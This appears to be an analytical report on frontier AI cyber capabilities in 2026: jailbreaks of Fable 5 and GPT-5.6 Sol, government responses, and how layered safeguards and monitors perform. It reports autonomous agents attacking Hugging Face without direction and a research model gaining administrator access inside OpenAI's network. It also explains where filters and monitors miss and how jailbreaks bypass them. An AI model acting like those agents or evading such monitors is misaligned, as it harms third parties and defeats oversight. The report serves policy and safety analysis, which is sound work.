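Anthropic and Meta also reported incidents involving Irregular's environment. Anthropic found three when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's July disclosure, and Meta reported one. Irregular later published a review of the incidents but did not say how many there were in total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complains in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that an outside reader could not check anything in the review.

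### Did the attack cross the Critical threshold?

Four days after OpenAI's first announcement, several AI safety advocates argued that the Hugging Face attack appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to halt further development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying the internal model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also told Nolan that the model looked Critical on a plain reading, because it had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how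 the threshold works.

The incident fits the second of the two routes to Critical much better than the first, which requires zero-day exploits across many hardened systems. The agents used several zero-days, but against only a few organisations' systems, and Johnson acknowledged that the exploits might not be severe enough.

The internal model comes close to the second route, a complete novel attack on hardened targets. To pass the test, its agents chose a target nobody had mentioned and got deep into its systems without human direction. OpenAI strengthened the critics' case by writing in its technical report that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

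One could reasonably object that the agents started with credentials users had carelessly exposed, and that a well-known company is not necessarily well defended. Hundreds of agents also shared the work, and it is unclear under the definition whether a model that needs that many copies of itself qualifies. That objection seems weak, because an attacker who can run one copy can often run many. It is harder to tell from outside whether Hugging Face was really a hardened target.

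The argument is much weaker for Sol. It reproduced another agent's exploit and failed to get wider access, so its attack was neither novel nor complete. The incident gives no strong reason to change Sol's High rating, which OpenAI had based largely on its failure to produce a complete exploit in VulnLMP.

OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson promised a technical report after a review, and the company said separately that it would take the matter to its safety committees. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated Sol's rating as High and announced that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra as the first model to be rated Critical, so neither model in the Hugging Face attack had received that rating. Astra did not take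 part in that attack, but a research model from the same family gained administrator access inside OpenAI's network on 19 July.

Neither announcement explains why the internal model fell short of Critical, but OpenAI's evidence for Astra suggests a possible reason. Astra turned unknown flaws into a complete attack on a hardened browser, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI may be reserving Critical for models that can do this to the best-defended software, in which case breaking into a company's cloud servers would not be enough. That restriction is defensible, but it isn't in the wording of the second route.

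The internal model's missing rating mattered less than it might have, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July anyway. A missing rating would have mattered more for Sol, which was already on sale.

Johnson also revived a complaint from February about a different part of the framework, which requires protections against a High model acting against its developer's intentions in large-scale internal use. OpenAI had replied then that the rule applied only to models that could work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI could no longer make that argument about the internal model after agents had spent days attacking another company.

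Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*.

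## How did the US government treat two models that could be jailbroken?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak that appears to have been minor. Four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, although AISI had found universal jailbreaks of it in every round of testing. US officials had asked OpenAI to limit access at first, but they did not stop the release, and no public rule explains why they treated the two models differently.

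### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he told that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

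The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening.

The legal basis was unusual. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but Fable 5 users receive only answers to their questions, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that as handing over the technology. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia, but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. Other developers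 therefore cannot tell from the letter what kind of jailbreak would bring the same response.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models it lists could also write the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

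Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and its first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, did not mention the exploit code. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the research paper and also thought the export controls were a mistake. Her Luta Security article, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, says the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. She argues that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a model that can't do this is worse at defence.

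Moussouris goes too far when she says this was not a bypass, because by her own account Fable 5 refused a direct request and then did much of the same work when the researchers asked differently. The bypass may still have been harmless, since Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. Blocking this broadly can leave a cautious developer with more reported jailbreaks. OpenAI lets people use Sol to look for flaws in code, so similar help from Sol might not have counted as a jailbreak.

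Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a much more serious claim from unnamed officials, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If true, this would explain the government's alarm, but it conflicts with Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's reading of the paper. Anthropic also said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

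About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about the jailbreak itself. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes one critic, Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, as saying that the letter's statements "contradict each other".

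### The government's reasons

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on 13 June. He claimed that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks also argued that any bypass giving access to a cyberweapon was serious. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because one account comes from a social media post and the other from an unnamed source.

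Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have been more worried on 12 June than after two weeks of testing.

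The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was never open to the public. Officials may have been worried about who was using it. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Anthropic's Mythos models and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If these reports are right, the jailbreak prompted the controls but wasn't the main reason for them.

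### What changed before Fable 5 came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Like OpenAI's 0% result on CyberGym, this figure covers only one known method. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that the company also agreed to collaborate on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

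The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of "diversion risks", which in export control means the risk that a product will reach people who shouldn't have it. He did not say how resistant to jailbreaks Fable 5 had to be.

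### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed US officials its plans and the models' capabilities before announcing GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the officials' request, it first gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal process because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users, but called the limited release the strongest path to a wide release within weeks.

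CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that no government permission "is required or granted" and that release decisions are entirely up to the companies.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. But the government had just forced a competitor's product off the market, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree to a request. Kessler made the threat fairly plain when he told Congress that companies now knew that if they did not follow the order's process, his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

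| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | Narrow, with no universal one found by 30 June | Universal ones in every AISI round |
| Already public when the government acted? | Yes, for three days | No |
| Government action | Export controls backed by civil and criminal penalties | A request to limit the preview |
| Effect on the public | No access from 12 June to 1 July | No access from 26 June to 9 July |
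| Repair | A new classifier for the reported technique | Work to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks |

### Was the treatment unequal?

On the public record, the government acted more harshly against the model with the less serious known jailbreak. *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan, 2026), an apparently AI-written article, makes this charge most bluntly, calling the difference a "policy asymmetry". Security experts had complained of uneven treatment before Sol was released. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the June controls left out Daybreak, an OpenAI product with similar abilities to find and repair flaws.

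It is unclear whether US officials knew about AISI's findings before Sol's release. OpenAI published them only on the day the model came out. AISI and CAISI work together, so CAISI may well have known, but that is a guess.

The published evidence suggests that Sol's safeguards were weaker than Fable 5's, so they don't seem to justify the government's different treatment of the two models. Anthropic says the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, whereas AISI often needed only hours to find one for Sol. But AISI had inside information about Sol's safeguards, and Anthropic does not say whether AISI had as much about Fable 5's. If it had much less, that may partly explain the different results.

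The best-documented justification for treating the models differently is timing. Fable 5 was already on sale with a working bypass, while OpenAI had time before Sol's public release to work on the jailbreaks it knew about. A government could reasonably treat the bypass in a product already on sale as more urgent. But AISI expected more jailbreaks of Sol, so the public version could probably be jailbroken too.

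Sol may also have been less dangerous. Mowshowitz guessed in June, based on OpenAI's preview card, that its hacking skill was only about a third of the way from GPT-5.5 to Mythos 5. However, AISI's later results suggest that Sol and Mythos 5 are roughly in the same class. Even a large gap would not by itself justify the controls on Fable 5, because Amazon's technique got nothing out of Fable 5 that weaker models couldn't do.

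OpenAI's announcement shows that it coordinated with officials and accepted a staged release. Anthropic had also worked with the government before its launch, so the companies differed only in how closely they cooperated. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic its release would be the first test of the June order. If Anthropic then seemed slow to respond, as officials claim, the government may have wanted to make an example of it, though that motive is conjecture.

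The political explanation is also unproven, though the administration's hostility towards Anthropic is well documented. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In response, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that this history raised serious questions about whether national security was the real motive. Sacks denied any connection.

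The request to OpenAI is some evidence against pure favouritism. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes it to show that the whole industry faced a new policy and Anthropic was not being singled out. But an agreed 13-day preview is much milder than a ban with 90 minutes' notice, and officials could apply a general policy more strictly to a company they dislike. Timing and distrust probably explain most of the difference, but the published documents don't show how much each mattered.

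### Is there a standard for jailbreak resistance?

The US has no public standard for how hard it must be to jailbreak a model with strong hacking skills before its developer can release it. OpenAI itself decided that Sol's safeguards were good enough for general release, on the recommendation of an internal safety group. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, described the government's approach to Politico as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

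The June order directs national security agencies to build a benchmark, which Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes as a classified measure of models' cyber capabilities. Such a benchmark could identify the models that need good safeguards, but it would not show whether the safeguards work.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The framework may contain a rule on jailbreaks, but while it remains secret, the public can't use it to check whether the government treats companies equally.

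Anthropic has proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The grade depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could get hold of it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. AISI's jailbreaks of Sol would probably score high on the range of attacks, since they were universal, and lower on how easily others could get hold of them, since AISI had expert staff and inside information. OpenAI has not published enough to grade them on added ability or effort.

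Even with an agreed scale, someone would have to decide which score should keep a model off the market. A rule against all jailbreaks would block every leading model, as Anthropic pointed out in June. A more practical rule might require that a skilled team with a stated level of access need at least a certain number of hours to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's results on Sol would be a natural starting point, but OpenAI would have to publish the times.

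The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is also voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could include a test of jailbreak resistance, but none of the commitments Reuters reports requires one.

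## How much protection can refusals and filters give?

Refusals and filters probably stop most casual attempts to misuse GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking. They did not stop AISI, which had inside information and found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Against a capable attacker, the safeguards mainly increase the effort required and the risk of getting caught. OpenAI has published some evidence about the added effort but very little about the chance of getting caught.

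### The layers around Sol

OpenAI's first layer of protection is refusal training, which teaches Sol to decline prohibited requests. After Sol's release, OpenAI tested several models on a fixed set of hostile cyber prompts, which other AI models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Sol refused 59% of them and GPT-5.5 refused 57%. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the test shows no clear improvement in Sol's refusals. Both models would presumably refuse a much larger share of harmful requests that are plainly worded, as most are.

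If Sol does not refuse a harmful request, other layers can still stop the answer. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. When a pattern in that activity suggests that harmful content may follow, the system pauses the answer, and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. In principle, this layer can respond to the internal activity even when the words look harmless. OpenAI applies it only to higher-risk uses.

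A two-stage monitor covers every conversation. A fast classifier passes anything about cybersecurity or biology to the safety reasoner. This first stage presumably saves a lot of computing power, because the reasoner doesn't process conversations about other topics. The reasoner is a different model from Sol, so an input that gets Sol to help won't necessarily get the reasoner to classify that help as harmless.

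Account enforcement works over a longer period. OpenAI can block more of a suspicious account's requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build products on Sol can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. Unlike the other layers, this one penalizes users for failed attempts.

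However, enforcement depends partly on the monitor, which supplies many of the warning signs. A jailbreak that evades the monitor therefore also weakens enforcement, though earlier failed attempts may still expose the attacker.

Unlike the other layers, trusted access depends on who the user is. Offering the most sensitive help to vetted users lets OpenAI block more of it for everyone else without cutting off every defender who needs it.

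### What a recall of 80.6% means

OpenAI tested the two-stage system on a deliberately hard set of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The monitor's recall, the share of harmful cases it caught, was 80.6% in cybersecurity and 94.8% in biology, so it missed about one in five of the harmful cyber cases in this set.

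This figure does not measure the failure rate on live traffic. OpenAI's monitor may do much better on crude requests, just as a spam filter that misses a fifth of the most convincing spam may still catch nearly all ordinary spam. It could also do much worse against a good jailbreak, because an attacker who finds an input that works will keep using it.

OpenAI also gives separate cyber figures for checking users' prompts (74.9%) and the model's answers (79.8%). The overall figure is 80.6%, barely higher than for answers alone. If it counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the two checks seem to miss mostly the same cases, because together they would catch about 95% if they failed independently.

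Recall doesn't measure false alarms, and OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Even a low rate can affect many people. Suppose Sol had a million conversations about cybersecurity and 1,000 of them were harmful. A monitor that caught all 1,000 but wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop 9,990 legitimate conversations, or about ten for every harmful one.

OpenAI says its safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the extra blocked activity was harmful. OpenAI accepts that the stricter blocking gets in the way of legitimate users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

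### OpenAI's case for layers

OpenAI argues that to cause severe harm, an attacker must succeed at a series of steps, with safeguards throughout. An attacker who gets one harmful answer must still complete the other steps, and each attempt takes time and gives OpenAI another chance to notice. The company also counts the benefit to defenders as a reason to accept some risk.

The argument about layers is strongest if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose Sol's 59% refusal rate and the monitor's 80.6% recall applied to the same requests. If they failed independently, about 8% would get past both (0.41 × 0.194). If Sol answered every request that the monitor missed, about 19% would. For biology, OpenAI trains Sol's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to share weaknesses. It doesn't say whether it does the same for cybersecurity.

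Averages like these matter less against a deliberate attacker, who searches for an input that gets past every layer rather than sending a random sample of requests. AISI found such inputs each time it looked, including some that kept working through long tasks, and expected to find more. I think this is strong evidence against the idea that many layers make a complete bypass rare.

It is weaker evidence against the rest of OpenAI's argument, because some of what an attack requires lies outside the model. In OpenAI's most severe scenarios, such as a self-spreading exploit in widely used software, existing groups lack some of the skills, hardware and money they would need, and they also have to avoid the target's defenders. A jailbroken Sol could help with the skills, but the attackers would still need the hardware and money and would still have to avoid the defenders.

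Small groups that attack many poorly defended systems need to complete far fewer steps. Someone who needs only a working exploit for an old web application may have little left to do after the model answers, so the argument for layered protection is less reassuring in such cases.

AISI's results also don't show whether OpenAI would catch a real attacker. A useful test would give a red team ordinary accounts, bought or opened as a criminal might, and count how many OpenAI suspended before the team finished a long task. A universal jailbreak would be much less useful than AISI's results suggest if OpenAI suspended 95% of the accounts early on, but enforcement would add little if it suspended only 5%.

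### Are jailbreaks getting harder to find?

Some systems' safeguards are getting harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first model's biological safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took over seven hours, and AISI had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

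AISI found that these improvements were uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to bypass than those against biological misuse. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

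| System | Misuse tested | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, 2024–2025 | Biological | AISI | Universal jailbreak in 10 minutes |
| Leading model six months later | Biological | AISI | Universal jailbreak in over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | AISI | Universal jailbreak in 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by July 2026 | Cyber | AISI | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
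| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyber and biological | Four private red teams | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

Something similar had happened with GPT-5.5. In six hours, AISI developed a jailbreak that got prohibited content from the model for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long, multi-turn tasks. OpenAI released the model even though AISI had been unable to verify the final fixes. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testers.

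Six hours was still a respectable result for cyber safeguards, given how easily AISI had broken most non-biological safeguards the year before. For Sol, OpenAI added activation classifiers and blocked far more activity, but AISI still broke the safeguards in hours. Without exact times, it's impossible to tell how much harder the classifiers made AISI's work, if at all.

Sol did better in an independent test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, describes a toolkit that automatically recombines parts of known jailbreaking techniques into new attacks. FAR.AI ran it against four models and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cybersecurity. It found no universal jailbreak of Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more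 than $14,000. Finding one for Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the areas tested and $24 for cybersecurity alone, and finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300.

FAR.AI's results are compatible with AISI's. FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, while AISI used experts who could see how Sol's safeguards reacted. FAR.AI also published its results almost three weeks after Sol's release, so it may have tested a version with more fixes. Together, the two tests suggest that Sol is hard to break with reused jailbreaks but much easier to break for experts with inside information. Most real attackers fall between FAR.AI's low-effort attacker and AISI's experts.

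A cost of $14,000 would put off many people, but not a group hoping to steal billions from a bank. The true cost may be far higher, since FAR.AI never found a jailbreak of Sol. It may also be lower for an expert, since FAR.AI says expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten for some models.

There is less outside evidence about newer models. For Astra, OpenAI reports that four private red teams found no jailbreak that unlocked prohibited help while preserving enough of the model's skill. The testers could see where in the system a block occurred, but OpenAI doesn't mention giving them the safety reasoner's written reasoning, which Sol's testers had. OpenAI itself, using privileged access, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It added mitigations and kept testing them. Astra can still be jailbroken, though probably less easily than Sol.

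Astra's system card has no jailbreak result from AISI. By 26 October, AISI had listed no post about jailbreaking a model newer than Sol, and it ran its December tests of the Astra models' hacking skill with the cyber safeguards switched off. The lack of a result matters because AISI was the tester that had jailbroken the previous two generations.

AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol may still be relevant to GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released in September and says has the same set of safeguards. The newer model itself refuses more often, though, rejecting 79.8% of the hostile cyber prompts compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

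### The same work for attackers and defenders

Better engineering can't completely solve the problem with cyber safeguards, because finding a flaw to fix it begins with the same work as finding one to exploit. A maintainer of an open-source program might ask Sol to look for memory errors in the code, and an attacker can download the same code and ask the same question. The two differ only in what they do with the answer, which the monitor can't detect.

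Security teams can use exploits for defense. They often have more reported flaws than they can fix at once, and a working exploit shows which ones are dangerous. It also lets them check that a repair works. A filter that blocks all exploit code would therefore slow some defenders down.

When OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.5, it asked outside advisers which security work the model should help with. According to OpenAI, they wanted much vulnerability research to stay available if the user owned the target, the code was open source or the work took place in a laboratory, and if the output was defensive, such as a crash report or a tested fix. They thought some advanced work was too sensitive for the public but important for verified defenders. These distinctions are sensible but hard to apply, because a model usually has to rely on the user's claim about who owns a system, and the fact that code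 is open source doesn't reveal what the user intends to do with the results.

Biology has less of this problem. AISI suggests that misuse may be easier to block without harming good work when the capability involved has fewer legitimate uses. That may be one reason OpenAI's monitor has higher recall in biology than in cyber, though the two test sets could also differ in difficulty.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. In response, OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme on 10 August into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that refuses fewer requests and has extra training in finding flaws and building exploits.

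OpenAI's tests show how often each version completes different kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Sol, public version | Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | No figure in the text |
| Cyber red teaming | 8% | 66% | No figure in the text |
| Advanced cyber requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

The advanced requests come from an internal OpenAI test and include bypassing login checks, gaining higher privileges on a system, and chaining exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of these requests.

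The jump from 1.5% to 95.0% measures willingness to answer ordinary requests. It doesn't measure resistance to attack, because nobody was trying to jailbreak the models. A model that refuses 98.5% of plain requests could still comply when given a good jailbreak. The jump doesn't measure skill either, since Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns.

The table also shows which layer blocks each kind of request. For the advanced requests, removing the guardrails around Sol made almost no difference, so Sol's own refusals did nearly all the blocking. For proof-of-concept exploits, Sol complied 90% of the time once the guardrails were removed. An attacker who wants that kind of help therefore mainly has to get past the filters. The only strong layer behind the filters is account enforcement.

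These figures also weaken OpenAI's claim that broad access helps defenders. The public version of Sol completes only one in 20 requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, so ordinary defenders miss out on much of what makes the model useful for security. They can still use it to review code or learn about security, for example. But as OpenAI tightens the filters to stop jailbreaks, broad access helps defenders less, and they depend more on the vetted programmes.

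### Checking the user instead of the request

Identity checks avoid the problem of guessing a user's intentions from a few lines of text. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page for applicants, the company may ask about an organisation, its security work and its planned defensive tasks, and does not approve every applicant. Daybreak also involves monitoring, legal promises about how members will use the models, and stronger account security. From 1 September, OpenAI required individual members to use a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

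These checks would deter many criminals, who generally don't want to give their names to a company that monitors them. But an approved employee can still misuse the model. An attacker who takes over an approved account also gets more help than most jailbreaks would give, and stealing these accounts becomes more worthwhile as Daybreak Red becomes more useful to defenders.

Vetting also becomes harder as trusted access expands. OpenAI's help page limits trusted access to approved internal work and prohibits using it to power products for customers. But in August, OpenAI began letting companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build the models into security products and services. This could help thousands of organisations that have no security researchers of their own, but it also means OpenAI has to rely on other companies to control some of the access.

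Monitoring across sessions addresses another gap, which is that a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI includes this possibility in its threat model for Astra. For accounts it considers high risk, the company now lets its monitors see a longer span of the user's activity and makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests. This approach is promising because serious attacks are long and leave a pattern. It also requires OpenAI to examine more of what people do with the model, and the company has not published how many attackers it catches this way or how many researchers it wrongly treats as high risk.

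### Releasing less

The surest way to prevent people from misusing a model is not to give them access to it. A restricted release protects even against undiscovered jailbreaks, which no filter is guaranteed to stop. With a few hundred known users, a company can also investigate suspicious behaviour by hand.

OpenAI did some of this with Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work at first, before adding defenders through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI still released the model to the public in September, with the full set of safeguards.

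Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Its existing filters had already done very well in outside tests, including FAR.AI's. The pause suggests that even a company with some of the strongest filters doesn't trust them to prevent misuse of its next models.

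Restricting a model to a chosen group excludes other defenders, often the small organisations that most need help. It also reduces the company's revenue, which puts the company under pressure to declare its filters good enough. And the restriction protects people only while no comparable model is available elsewhere. FAR.AI points out that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try others, so the whole system is only about as secure as the capable model with the weakest safeguards.

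### How long the protection can last

These safeguards give protection roughly until open-weight models have the same capabilities. Anyone can download open-weight models, and AISI's trends report explains that users can cheaply remove their refusals and switch off any extra monitors. The developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it doesn't control, and account bans don't stop someone running a model on their own computers.

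In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models on cyber tests by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's results for general ability are roughly consistent with this. CAISI judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

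If the same gap applied to Sol, a downloadable model with similar hacking skill would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. For Astra, the range would be January to April 2027. These dates are extrapolations, and the gap could widen again if developers of open models fall behind or decide not to publish their best work. But they suggest that even perfect safeguards on Sol would have delayed attackers' access to its skills by only months.

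A delay of a few months can still be valuable. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning that a capability exists and attackers being able to use it cheaply. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare. They have even less time against an attacker who has a jailbreak. Sol's safeguards are therefore worth more if defenders use the delay well.

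The most obvious use is to fix flaws faster. A fix protects a system against every attacker, whichever model they use and whether or not they have a jailbreak. It is also the only measure here that does not depend on recognising bad intentions.

Finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in one popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges, three critical flaws in a popular database, and at least five in a mobile operating system. When OpenAI announced the model, it was still working with partners to report and repair them. People have to check each report before they can repair the flaw, and some owners rarely update their machines.

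Attackers can have a working exploit before a repair reaches users. In Irregular's test, Sol built one in five hours, and the repair took four days to reach users. If it had taken one day, they would still have been exposed for 19 hours.
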